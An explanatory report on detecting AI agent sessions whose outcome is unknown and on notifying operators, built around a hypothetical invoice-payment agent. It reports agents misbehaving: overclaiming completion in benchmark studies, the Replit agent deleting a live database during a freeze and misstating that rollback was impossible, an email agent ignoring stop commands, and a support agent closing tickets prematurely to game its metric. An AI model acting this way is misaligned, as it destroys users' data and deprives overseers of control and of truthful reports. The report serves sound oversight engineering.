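# Notifying human operators when an AI agent session ends in an unknown state

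## What an unknown completion state is and why a person should be told

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Companies give agents work that runs for minutes or hours with nobody watching, such as repairing a program or paying a bill. A session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own permissions and log. Most sessions end with some usable sign of how they went, but others stop without one because a process crashed, a network connection dropped or the agent stopped in the middle of a plan. A session is in an unknown completion state when no trustworthy evidence shows whether its task succeeded, failed or stopped partway.

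The operator here is the person or team that runs the agent and has authority to stop it and settle its work. Other sources use the word differently. The EU's AI Act uses it to cover the makers, importers, distributors and professional users of an AI system. Anthropic uses it for businesses that build products on its models, and OpenAI gave the name to an agent it released in 2025. In Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling computing jobs, an operator is a step in a workflow, not a person. Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.operators.agent* defines an operator that starts an agent session on Anthropic's servers, sends it an instruction and waits for it to finish.

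An unknown completion state matters mainly because of side effects, which are changes the agent makes outside its own session, such as payments, sent messages, or deleted files. Losing a session that only read documents wastes some computing time, but if the session could move money, somebody has to find out whether it did.

### Four conditions of a stopped session

A session that has stopped making progress is a known success if evidence, such as a bank's confirmation, shows that the agent did the task. It is a known failure if evidence shows that the agent did not do the task and how far it got. It is paused if it is still active and waiting for a person's decision. If none of these applies, its state is unknown.

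Existing software is inconsistent in how it distinguishes these states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent tasks lists states for completed, failed and "input required", and one for a task in "an unknown or indeterminate state". But the label of that last state ends in "unspecified", which Google's interfaces use by convention as a placeholder for a field nobody has filled in, so probably little software sets it on purpose when an agent vanishes. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has statuses for working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled, but none for unknown. A task whose worker died an hour ago can still be listed as "working", just like a healthy one. Even "cancelled" doesn't show how much the task changed, since it can make half its changes before someone cancels it.

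A session's completion state is unknown when the available evidence doesn't show whether the agent did something, such as make a payment, even though it either did or didn't. The session's own log doesn't always settle the question. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, acknowledges that its chat logs may not capture all of an agent's actions and that a session's early end does not prove the agent misbehaved. To settle an unknown session, a person or a program has to compare the log with the records of the systems the agent acted on, a process called reconciliation.

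A notice is a message telling an operator that a session's outcome is unknown. It differs from a request for approval, which holds an action back until a person answers. By the time an operator gets a notice, the action may already have happened and the session may no longer be running. A notice also differs from an incident report, which a company sends to a regulator under legal duties with their own thresholds and deadlines. A notice stays inside the organisation, and the operator who receives it usually does not yet know whether anything went wrong.

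### A payment with no reply

A hypothetical company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day to pay its suppliers' invoices. Each session lasts two hours, so about 167 are running at any moment if they start at even intervals throughout the day. One session checks an invoice, sends the bank a payment instruction, and loses contact before the bank replies.

The instruction may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have received it and then refused it, made the payment, or queued it for the evening. The company can't tell which happened, because its log shows only that the instruction went out and nothing came back. If the company starts a new session to pay the invoice, it may pay twice, but if it does nothing, the supplier may go unpaid.

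A simple calculation shows when it is worth asking the bank whether it has paid. Let *p* be the chance that the bank has paid or will pay, *D* the cost of a duplicate payment (chasing the refund, and losing the money if the supplier is slow or insolvent) and *L* the cost of a missed one. Retrying costs *pD* on average and doing nothing costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so retrying is the better guess only when *p* is below *L*/(*L* + *D*). If *D* is 900 euros and *L* is 300, both invented figures, that threshold is one in four. At *p* = 0.5, retrying costs 450 euros on average and doing nothing costs 150, while having a clerk spend ten minutes asking the bank costs perhaps 10 and removes the need to guess. At *p* = 0.99, doing nothing costs 3 euros on average and the call isn't worth making, but the company would need some reason to believe the 0.99.

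Retrying is still the standard response in software. H Company, which sells agents, advises in its documentation that customers can retry a timed-out session with a longer time limit or a smaller task. That is sensible if the agent was only looking something up, but a retry can also repeat side effects. *"Done!" Is Not a Return Code* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, lists three examples: an email, a request to merge code and a change to a database. Some banks and payment services recognise a repeated reference number and ignore the second instruction, which makes a retry harmless. This only works if the second session reuses the first one's reference, and an agent starting again from the invoice may well create a new one.

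### The argument for a mandatory notice

Notification is strictly mandatory when neither the agent nor the application around it can decide against it. Sato (2026) states this principle in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*: "An agent cannot opt out; an application cannot suppress it." The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can file with the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, and it expires on 10 December 2026. It assigns notification to a separate governing component, which tracks the session's state and contacts a list of designated people in order. Sato contrasts this with CHEQ, another proposed protocol, in which the agent chooses whether to ask a person for confirmation.

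The draft covers the invoice case less well than its principle suggests. Sato lists silent stalls among the failures the mechanism should prevent, but none of its ten triggers is a loss of contact with a session. The closest is a threshold that the designer can set on patterns in the event log. The draft requires a check of this threshold after each new log entry, so a silent session, which writes no entries, doesn't prompt the required check. An implementer could add a timer or define an extra trigger.

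The case for a mandatory rule rests on four claims of unequal strength: a crashed agent cannot report its own crash, an agent's account of its work can be wrong, credentials and half-finished changes remain after the session ends, and people cannot intervene in something they don't know about.

A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, yet some systems rely on the agent to announce that it has finished. Under Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle*, an agent may keep working until it reports itself idle, and if its process dies, that report never comes. Agents have also often stopped without reporting anything in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, drew on 8,190 published runs of agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, and set aside 3,120 in which the agent had stopped mid-task and written no status. The models in those runs, GPT-4o among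 them, are old, and the share is probably lower today. Because an agent can stop without reporting it, something outside the agent has to watch it, for instance by using timeouts or regular "still alive" signals. That does not settle whether a person has to be told.

The evidence that agents misdescribe their work is larger and more recent. *MCAIR* (2026) uses two yes-or-no values, one for whether the agent completed the task and another for whether it claimed completion in its final report. A report can overstate the work, or understate it when the agent finished the task but didn't say so. For invoices, understatement is the more expensive error because someone may pay again. A lost session fits neither category because it has no final report.

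Overstatement is frequent where researchers have looked for it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve current models to review sets of files, then checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though the test was lenient and counted reading a single line as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Advani's main data come from customer-service tasks, where the test environment records whether a refund or a booking change took place. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. Across all 9,876 runs, including the successful ones, the rate of false success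 was about 6%.

In a third customer-service setting, telephone support, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of the device, Advani found false success in just 3% of failures. Advani acknowledges that one such setting can't establish the cause, but the result fits the idea that an outside check is more reliable than the agent's own report. False success also occurs outside benchmarks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had working email accounts and file systems. In several cases, an agent reported a task complete while the state of the system contradicted it.

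In a well-documented case from ordinary use in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with the agent of Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing during a freeze, but it deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to Lemkin's posts, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the agent then told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, and Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also undoes database changes. SaaStr's explanation is that the agent had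 no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin told Fortune that, had he known what he learned later, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database and found it was wrong. Accounts differ on whether the agent invented user records to cover the damage. In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) writes that it invented 4,000 for this purpose, whereas The Register lists the fictional records as a separate error. SaaStr does maintain that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.

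In that session, the agent described a recoverable loss as permanent, and an operator who believed it would have given up data that still existed. The case is not evidence about silent crashes, because nobody lost contact with the session and Lemkin was there to question the agent.

Whether credentials and half-finished changes outlive the session depends more on engineering. An access token, the digital key an agent uses to log in to another system, commonly stays valid until a set expiry time, even if the process that held it has ended. Work that the agent has handed to other systems also continues. tianpan.co's *The Async Tool Call That Resolved After the User Already Closed the Conversation* (2026), another post on the same blog, describes software that aborts the agent when the user disconnects but leaves the job it had dispatched running in a queue. The post gives no data, but published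 code shows a version of the problem. When someone kills the controlling job for an agent session, Apache Airflow has to make a separate call to archive the session on Anthropic's side. If that call fails, the code logs a warning, which a person may not see. A company can reduce this problem without alerting anyone by issuing short-lived tokens and revoking them as soon as contact drops, but revoking a token does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

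Operators need to know about a problem before they can intervene, but knowing is often not enough. Huang describes how a researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email and saw it begin deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. A notice is of little use unless it reaches someone who can shut down the process and withdraw its access without relying on the agent.

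Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a program could receive the notice instead of a person. The program could ask the bank about the payment reference, and a clear answer would settle the outcome. So the argument supports a duty to tell a person only when automatic checks can't settle what happened. In those cases, there is good reason not to let the application decide whether to tell someone. It has only the evidence the agent left behind, it may have crashed along with the agent, and assuming that all is well has no apparent consequences until the supplier calls. This reason is weaker for sessions that don't have permission to change anything. An operator could sensibly decide in advance not to receive notices for those sessions, which is different from letting the software decide case by case.

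### The objection from volume

The most serious objection to a duty to notify is that it may produce more messages than people can read. Unread notices protect no one, and frequent unimportant ones make people slower to answer those that matter, an effect known as alert fatigue. It helps somewhat that a mandatory notice can wait in a queue instead of interrupting someone at once, as a page does, but someone still has to work through the queue.

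Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many notices operators would receive. If one in a thousand of the invoice company's sessions ends in an unknown state, its operators receive two notices a day. If one in twenty does, they receive 100, which would take 25 hours of work a day at an assumed 15 minutes each. The count also depends on what evidence the company accepts as trustworthy. If it sent a notice for every session in which the agent's final report was false or misleading, it would send about 125 a day at the 6% rate Advani found across customer-service runs. It would send nearly 1,100 at the rate Smyth and colleagues found in file reviews, where more than half of all runs ended in a misleading response. Neither rate carries over directly to payments, which leave a bank record that a program can look up. No person has to read about a session settled by such a lookup.

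## Detecting that a session's outcome is unknown

A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the company needs a monitor, a separate program that watches sessions. The monitor must rely on indirect signs. A session's closing record may never appear, its heartbeats may stop, or its lease or time limit may run out. The agent may also stay busy without making progress, or finish with a claim of success that the target system does not confirm. Each sign misses failures that another would catch, and most sometimes appear when nothing is wrong.

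### A missing end record

The easiest check compares the sessions that started with the sessions that ended. It needs a list of open sessions that survives if the program that opened them crashes. Under *Tasks*, the part of the Model Context Protocol standard for long-running work, a server must store a task durably before it returns the task's identifier, and the client should save the identifier so that it can ask about the task after a crash. A client that loses the identifier can no longer look it up, because the July 2026 version dropped the November 2025 version's command for listing tasks (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). The change is defensible because a badly protected list could have exposed one customer's tasks to another, but a company now has to keep its own register of open sessions.

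Some proposals make the end record compulsory. *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion to the escalation draft, requires a governing component to write a closing record on every path by which a session can end, including failures. *AGTP Session Protocol* (Hood, 2026), another individual proposal, requires a final record that gives the reason for the ending and is signed by the party that ended the session. A party that has crashed can't sign anything, so the monitor has to treat a missing record as the sign of trouble. Someone therefore has to decide how long the monitor should wait before treating the record as missing.

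### Why silence is ambiguous

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. When heartbeats stop arriving, the program may have stopped running, it may be slow, or the network may have lost the messages.

The two generals problem, which dates from the 1970s, is the classic illustration of the trouble with lost messages. Two armies will win only if they attack together, and their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack until she knows that the other has agreed. He sends a confirmation, but now he can't attack until he knows that it arrived. No number of messages can solve this. Suppose some exchange did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The guarantee must hold even if the enemy captures the last messenger, so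 the generals could leave that message out. That would give them a shorter exchange that works, which contradicts the assumption that they already had the shortest.

An agent that has sent a payment instruction and heard nothing back is in a similar position to the generals. Extra confirmations only move the doubt to the last message, whose sender can't know whether it arrived. But the company is better off than the generals because it doesn't have to act at dawn. It can ask the bank about the payment an hour later, over a connection that works.

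Delays make crashes hard to detect even on a network that loses no messages. In a 1996 paper on unreliable failure detectors, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg judged detectors by two properties. A detector is complete if it eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accurate if it does not suspect processes that are still running. A timeout can't guarantee both when messages and computations have no maximum duration, because a live process might always take longer than the detector waits. A longer timeout therefore reduces false suspicions but slows the detection of real crashes.

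Chandra and Toueg also proved that processes can reach agreement even if the detector makes infinitely many mistakes, provided that it meets some weak conditions and most of the processes stay up. For agent sessions, this suggests that false suspicions matter less than how the monitor responds to them. If the monitor asks the bank about the payment, a false suspicion leads to just one unnecessary query. But if it starts a new session to pay the invoice, the slow session may still be running, and the supplier could be paid twice.

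It is hard to choose a timeout for an agent because its steps vary so much in length. In AEP, the agent repeatedly receives information about its task, reasons, plans, requests an action and reads the response. Sato deliberately leaves the reasoning step unspecified, and the governing component may receive no messages during it. From outside, a model call that takes ten minutes looks the same as a dead process. A dropped connection is also weak evidence that a session has ended, since Hood's proposal includes persistent sessions, which can lose their connection and resume later under the same identifier.

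### How many missed heartbeats to tolerate

Suppose each session at the invoice company sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds. A two-hour session sends 240, and 2,000 sessions send 480,000 a day. Suppose also that the network loses 1% of them, each independently of the others. If the monitor suspects a session after *k* misses in a row, the expected number of false suspicions a day is roughly

2,000 × (240 − *k* + 1) × 0.01^*k*

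because each session offers 240 − *k* + 1 places where a run of *k* misses could begin.

| Misses in a row before suspicion | False suspicions a day | Delay in detecting a real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | up to 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 48 | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 3 | about 0.5, or one every two days | 60 to 90 seconds |
| 4 | about 0.005, or one every seven months | 90 to 120 seconds |

If one session in a thousand loses contact for good, the company has two genuine cases a day. The two-miss rule also raises 48 false suspicions a day, so only about one suspicion in 25 is genuine. Under the three-miss rule, about four in five are genuine, which is a large improvement for a half-minute delay. A crashed agent does no further damage in that time, but one that is still running out of contact might.

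These figures depend on losses being independent, but in real networks losses cluster because a congested link or a restarting router drops many messages in a row. Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of also being lost. The two-miss rule then produces about 1,200 false suspicions a day and the three-miss rule about 600. Waiting for one more miss only halves the number, instead of cutting it a hundredfold as it did with independent losses. To get below one false suspicion a day, the monitor would have to wait for 13 misses, or about six and a half minutes.

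Losses also cluster across sessions. If the monitor's own network connection fails for 90 seconds, all of the roughly 167 running sessions miss three heartbeats. The three-miss rule falsely flags them all as suspected crashes at once, producing nearly a year's worth of false suspicions under the independent model. So the company should set its threshold from its own records of gaps between heartbeats, and the monitor should check whether many sessions' heartbeats stopped arriving at the same time before it treats each session as a separate crash.

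### Leases, time limits and step limits

A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. A session that pays an invoice might hold a lease on that invoice, and no other session may pay it until the lease ends. Each renewal shows that the session is still running, as a heartbeat does, but the agent must also stop work if it can't renew. In principle, the session and its monitor can then both treat the session as over, even if they can't communicate.

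The arrangement fails if their clocks disagree, or if the agent's machine freezes, wakes after the lease has run out, and sends the payment before checking the time. Hood addresses the first problem by requiring a session's expiry to follow the governing platform's time rather than the participants' own, but this doesn't prevent the second. A stronger remedy is to give each new lease a higher number and have the target system refuse any instruction with an old number. A company can build this into its own systems but not into a bank's.

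In AEP, a session closes when the agent's credential expires, so the credential works partly as a lease. If the agent crashes and nothing else intervenes, its session stays listed as active until that expiry.

In the Model Context Protocol, each task can have a time-to-live, after which the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. One example in the specification sets this to an hour, so a server could mark a two-hour session as failed while it was still running. The "failed" label would then mean only that the time had passed. If the server has deleted the task, the client gets an error such as "Task not found". In either case, the monitor should treat the outcome as unknown unless it has other evidence.

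An overall time limit catches agents that keep sending heartbeats but never finish, but it reacts slowly. If the limit is three hours, a session that dies after ten minutes can go unnoticed for another two hours and fifty minutes, so the limit works best as a backstop. A step limit, which caps the number of actions or rounds of reasoning, stops an agent that keeps repeating itself but can't detect one that has died, since a dead agent takes no steps.

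### Busy agents that get nowhere

A heartbeat often comes from the program that hosts the agent, and that program can keep sending it while the agent repeats the same failed action. *Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026) makes a similar objection to simple "ping" checks, which show only that a server process is running. Sending the heartbeat from the agent's own loop after each completed step gives better evidence but requires a longer timeout because some steps are slow.

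Even a completed step may not be progress. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) paraphrase a user of the Cursor coding tool who reported that their agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A monitor that counted log entries would have rated that session as very active. For invoices, a better measure is whether the invoice has moved from "received" to "checked" to "instructed" within the usual time. Open-ended work such as research doesn't have these stages, so the monitor may have to rely on cruder signs, like repeated identical actions or spending far above the norm.

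Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, then used a language model to find 6,623 examples in 4,367 posts. The largest category, with 1,017 examples (15.4%), was agents that kept running or consuming resources without meaningful progress. Agents misdescribed their own actions in 679 examples (10.3%) and stopped before finishing in 301 (4.5%).

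These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often sessions fail. People post about what annoys them, and the collection leans towards coding communities. The language model was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers found in a validation sample. The researchers also excluded outages and slow service, which leaves out many of the crashes and lost connections that produce silent sessions.

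A survey of 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 estimated how common each failure was. Each participant read scenarios for five of the 23 failures, so only 14 to 17 people rated each one. Eleven of 17 had experienced an agent running on without progress, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 83%. Participants reported only whether this had ever happened to them, not how often. The result is enough to justify a check for lack of progress, but the invoice company can't use it to predict how many of its 2,000 daily sessions will trigger that check.

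Complaints about early stopping, wasted resources and idle running may be becoming more common. Their combined share rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may be handing over larger tasks as models get better at following instructions.

### Early stops and unconfirmed success

An agent that stops early usually hands control back, and a user who is present can tell it to continue. That may be why participants in the survey rated early stopping as one of the less serious failures, at about 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. In an unattended session, nobody is there to notice. The process exits normally and the monitor records no error, even if the agent checked the invoice but never paid it. Sessions that end normally therefore still need a check on what the agent did.

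The same check catches false claims of success. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a user who found out later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Across the 23 failures, participants generally considered the ones they expected to be hardest to notice the most serious (rank correlation −0.61), and these included misreported actions. Advani's customer-service data and the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues are still better evidence for rates per run.

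The monitor can test a claim by looking for the claimed effect in the system that the agent was supposed to change, which is a small, automatic form of reconciliation. It must check a record that the agent can't write. Another user described a support agent that was measured on how fast it resolved tickets and learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A monitor that checked the ticket system would have found those tickets closed, as the agent claimed. Similarly, if the agent fills in the company's own "paid" field, the bank's ledger is better evidence of payment.

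If the bank holds payments until the evening, a look-up at noon will find no completed payment, but that doesn't yet show that the agent's claim is false. The monitor should call a claim unconfirmed only after the time that confirmation normally takes for that type of action.

### Which protocols can record an unknown outcome

Once the monitor has decided that it can't tell what happened, it needs somewhere to write that down. Current protocols give it little help.

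| Specification | States | Can it record an unknown outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | submitted, working, input required, authorisation required, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, and either "unspecified" or "unknown" | Only loosely, and implementations differ |
| Model Context Protocol | working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled | No |
| Agent Execution Protocol | active, awaiting a human decision, stalled, following Plan B, closed | No |
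| Agent Health State | healthy, degraded, unhealthy, unknown | No, because "unknown" describes the agent and not one session |

A2A is a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different makers can give each other tasks. Google Cloud labels some of the protocol's task states terminal, meaning the task is over, and others interrupted, meaning the task is waiting for something. "Unspecified" has neither label. The *Enum TaskState* page of one library for the Rust programming language lists "Unspecified" but not "Unknown", while the same page of another lists "Unknown" but not "Unspecified", probably because the libraries follow different versions of the protocol. A company that connects agents through both libraries would have to translate between the two states.

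A rule about who applies the "unknown" label matters more than the label itself. A dead agent can't change its own status from "working" to "unknown", so the server that stores the task, or a monitor, has to do it after a set period of silence.

The Model Context Protocol defines its task statuses clearly, but the labels can mislead an operator who reads them as plain English. "Completed" means the request produced a result, which may be an error. The specification's example of a completed task contains the message "Failed to process request: invalid input". A monitor that checks only the status would therefore count a refused payment as a success. "Failed" is for errors in JSON-RPC, the message format the protocol uses for requests and replies. The protocol's C# library makes the same distinction.

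Cancelling a task whose outcome is unknown does not resolve the uncertainty either. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task can still finish. The specification also lets the client delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, so an operator who may later need to find out what the task did should keep its identifier.

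Liang's draft defines an agent as "unknown" if it has no health monitoring or had fewer than ten requests in the period under review. An agent counts as healthy if at least 95% of requests get a valid response over a set period. Liang suggests 24 hours, so a single lost payment would hardly change the percentage. Liang also advises waiting at least five minutes between checks, which is ten times the heartbeat interval in the example. The draft could help a company decide whether to give an agent new work, but not find out what happened to work already under way.

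### The stalled state in AEP

AEP is the closest match for this topic because it combines a state for stuck sessions with a duty to tell a person. Like the escalation draft, it is an individual Internet-Draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not endorsed it. Version 02, dated 30 June 2026, appears to be the latest and expires on 30 December.

Under AEP, the agent has to ask the governing component for permission before each action that would change the record it is working on. The component must declare the session STALLED in any of these situations:

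- The agent has received five denials in a row without an approval. Five is the default, which designers can change.
- No route that the agent has authority to take leads to the goal, and no compensating action, meaning one that would offset an earlier step, is available.
- The agent has switched to a fallback plan and has exhausted that too.
- The agent has exceeded its permitted number of iterations.

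The component must then log the stall, refuse further actions and notify the responsible person through Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism. The notice has the middle of three urgency levels and should include the reason for the stall and the earlier denials. The person can set a new goal, activate the fallback plan, start a full escalation or close the session. If nobody responds in time, the session closes with the reason "STALL_TIMEOUT". The draft prescribes the same reason when a person closes the session, so the closing reason alone doesn't show whether anyone responded.

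Sato's definitions describe a stalled session as one without progress over a number of iterations "or time window", but none of the four conditions measures time, so none of them detects a session that has gone silent. An agent that crashes while reasoning, for example, receives no denials and uses up no iterations. AEP lets designers limit how long the record may stay in one state, and reaching that limit can suspend the session until a person decides. This could catch a silent session, provided that the implementer runs a clock that doesn't depend on the agent's next message.

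AEP can also check claims of success. Before the session begins, the agent or its operator can submit an expected outcome declaration, which names the target state, the conditions for success and the conditions under which the agent must not claim success. Nobody can change the declaration after the component records it. When the session closes, the component compares the final state with the declaration and records a full match, a partial match, a match with the fallback plan or no match. The draft requires a declaration only for agents in the most autonomous class. It recommends one for an invoice agent in the middle class, but the agent could run without it.

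However, the comparison uses the component's own record, so it does not catch the invoice case. AEP treats each change of state, or transition, as atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. The component checks the agent's credential and the applicable rules, then writes the change to its log. The transition counts as complete only after that write succeeds. None of these steps involves an outside system. The component may send notifications afterwards, but the transition stands even if one fails.

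Suppose the company uses such a notification to send the payment instruction. If the notification fails, the bank receives nothing and the supplier isn't paid, but the record shows a completed payment step. The declared outcome can then match exactly, because the record has reached its target state. If the agent instead calls the bank first and the log write then fails, the bank may have paid the supplier while AEP treats the transition as never having occurred.

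## Deciding which sessions need a person, and how soon

When a session appears to be lost, software can keep the damage from growing, and can often find out what happened, before anyone needs to be notified. The order of the steps matters. The invoice company should stop the session, cut off its access and check with the bank before it considers paying again.

### Stopping the session

The monitor should first record that the session's outcome is unknown, so that a crash during the later steps still leaves an open record. Then it should stop the agent. A silent agent may still be working, and if it is, any payment status the monitor retrieves may soon be out of date. If the monitor can reach the agent's machine, it can end the process. Otherwise it has to block the agent by suspending its credentials.

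A request may already be on its way through the network when the company suspends the agent. If the suspension happens at 14:01, an instruction sent at 14:00 can still reach the bank at 14:02. Jarmak (2026) makes the same point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about processes that have lost their lease.

Suspending credentials can also do harm. If all 167 running sessions share one credential, suspending it to stop one session cuts off the other 166 and may put them in an unknown state too. An agent cut off after deleting a supplier's old bank details but before entering the new ones leaves a worse record than one that finishes. Jarmak recommends separate identities for reading and writing, with write access granted for one limited operation at a time. The company can then withdraw a single session's write access and still look things up.

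### Asking the bank

The monitor can now start reconciliation by asking the bank about the payment reference. If the bank has made the payment or refused it, the outcome is known. If the bank has no record of the payment, a delayed instruction may still arrive, so the monitor should ask again later or ask the bank to block the reference.

If the query times out, the payment's status is still unknown. Jarmak handles a similar problem in software testing by allowing each check three results: accepted, rejected and indeterminate. An indeterminate result means there is no proof that the check ran on the right thing, so the remedy is to repeat it. A monitor that can record only "paid" or "not paid" is likely to record some failed queries as "not paid".

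Jarmak's design also has two states that most agent protocols lack, "unknown external state" and "reconcile required". These belong to the job, not to any one attempt at it. If an agent crashes while paying an invoice, the attempt ends, but the job stays open until there is independent evidence to close it.

### Retrying with an idempotency key

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending 900 euros isn't. An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving system can detect repeats and carry out the request only once.

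Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company handles repeated requests. In version 1 of its programming interface, the server saves the first response to each request it begins executing and returns that response to any repeat with the same key, even if the response was a server error. If the details of the repeat differ from the original, the server returns an error instead. In version 2, a repeat can also finish work that failed partway.

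A retry with such a key can often settle the outcome. If the payment went through, the company gets the original confirmation, and if the instruction never arrived, the retry makes the payment. Adyen, another payment company, likewise tells customers they can safely retry with the same key after a timeout.

The protection from an idempotency key expires. Stripe's API v1 can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and after that it treats any reuse of the key as a new request. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours. If a session disappears at 18:00 on Friday and a clerk retries the payment at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed, so the retry could pay the supplier twice at either company. The clerk has to look up the original payment before retrying.

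Each request must also have its own key, which every retry reuses. Jarmak points out that a new key for each attempt makes every retry look like new work, while a key that is too broad merges separate requests. A key for each supplier would block the second of two genuine invoices from the same supplier. A company that uses random keys, as Stripe suggests, must store each one outside the session before sending the request, or it may lose the key when the agent crashes. A key built from the invoice and instalment numbers avoids this problem because any program can rebuild it.

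The program that runs the agent, not the agent, should create the idempotency key and save the exact request. If a second session reuses the key but words the payment description differently, Stripe returns an error because the requests don't match. The error prevents a double payment but doesn't show whether the first payment went through.

Many systems don't accept idempotency keys. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, advises retrying after a network timeout, with increasingly long waits, before reporting a failure to the model. Without a key, retrying is safe only for actions that nobody else would notice being repeated, such as a file search. This is the same distinction Jarmak makes.

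In a small demonstration, Jarmak killed a program after it had sent a code-hosting service a request to merge a change but before it had recorded the result. When a simple version of the program recovered, it repeated the request and reported success without alerting anyone. A guarded version had recorded the planned request before sending it. When it recovered, it found that record with no result, so it didn't send the request again, marked the run as failed and alerted a person. One demonstration can't show how often either outcome would occur, but the invoice company needs its program to behave like the guarded version when the bank can't recognise a repeated request.

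Such a guard went wrong in another of Jarmak's systems, which treated a harmless read and an irreversible change as one unit of work. When the read failed temporarily, the system marked the whole unit as finished and stopped reporting it, although it had never made the change. A watchdog program that relied on the same records also stopped sending alerts. The invoice company's monitor should therefore keep its list of unknown sessions separate from the records that the agents' software uses.

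### Compensating for a step that may not have happened

In a long procedure, designers can define a compensating action for each step that can't simply be undone, such as a refund for a payment. This arrangement, called a saga, works only if the program running it has an accurate record of which steps took place. Otherwise, the invoice company might ask the supplier to return a payment that never arrived, which would create a second problem.

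A compensating action is safe in an unknown session only if it does nothing when the original step did not happen. So the company can send "cancel payment 4471 if you are still holding it" while the bank is holding payments for the evening, but it should not send "send back 900 euros" until it knows the payment went through. The cancellation also needs to be safe to repeat, because the reply to it can get lost too.

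### In-doubt transactions

Databases have had a version of this problem for decades. Two-phase commit is a procedure for making a change in several databases or in none of them. In the first phase, a coordinator sends each database a request to prepare. A database that accepts saves enough information to complete or undo the change, and must then follow the coordinator's decision. In the second phase, the coordinator sends them all a command to make the change permanent (commit) or undo it (roll back).

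If a database has agreed to commit a transaction but loses contact before it learns the decision, it can't safely commit or roll back. The other databases may have done either, and a wrong guess would leave them inconsistent. The transaction is then in doubt. According to Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions*, the cause can be a server crash, a lost connection or a software error. A background process settles the transaction once the fault is repaired, but until then the database blocks reads and writes of the affected data.

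Oracle's *Manually Committing an In-Doubt Transaction* gives an example close to the invoice case. One database commits, but its confirmation never reaches the coordinator. Inventory data that other transactions need stays locked, so an administrator can force the local part of the transaction to commit. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* explains that administrators don't have to do anything in an ordinary failure, but can force a commit or a rollback in a long outage to release locked data.

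IBM calls such a choice a heuristic decision. If it contradicts what the other databases did, the transaction becomes "heuristic mixed", and the operator must find out what happened at every other location and make the records consistent again. IBM's *When to force commit and rollback operations and when to cancel resynchronization* therefore advises gathering as much information as possible before deciding.

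Databases leave the choice to a person because waiting protects the data but can be expensive for the business. The software can't judge what a day without inventory data would cost, or whether that cost outweighs the risk of inconsistent records. An administrator can also look elsewhere for evidence of the outcome. In Oracle's design, one designated database always commits first, so its records can show whether the transaction was committed. Oracle warned in its guide to version 10g, from the early 2000s, that forcing a transaction can cause consistency problems, but its *Managing Distributed Transactions* still describes a list of in-doubt transactions that administrators can use to resolve them by hand.

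If the bank offers no "prepare" step, the invoice company can't use two-phase commit with it, but it can copy the lock by marking the invoice as in doubt and barring every session from paying it. The lock does little harm until the invoice falls due, which usually leaves time for the bank to answer. Unlike a database administrator, the company can't force an outcome on the bank's side and can only ask about the payment, cancel it or pay again.

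### A rule for grading unsettled sessions

Some sessions will remain unsettled after these checks. Three questions can help the company decide whether each session needs a log entry, a queued notice or a page.

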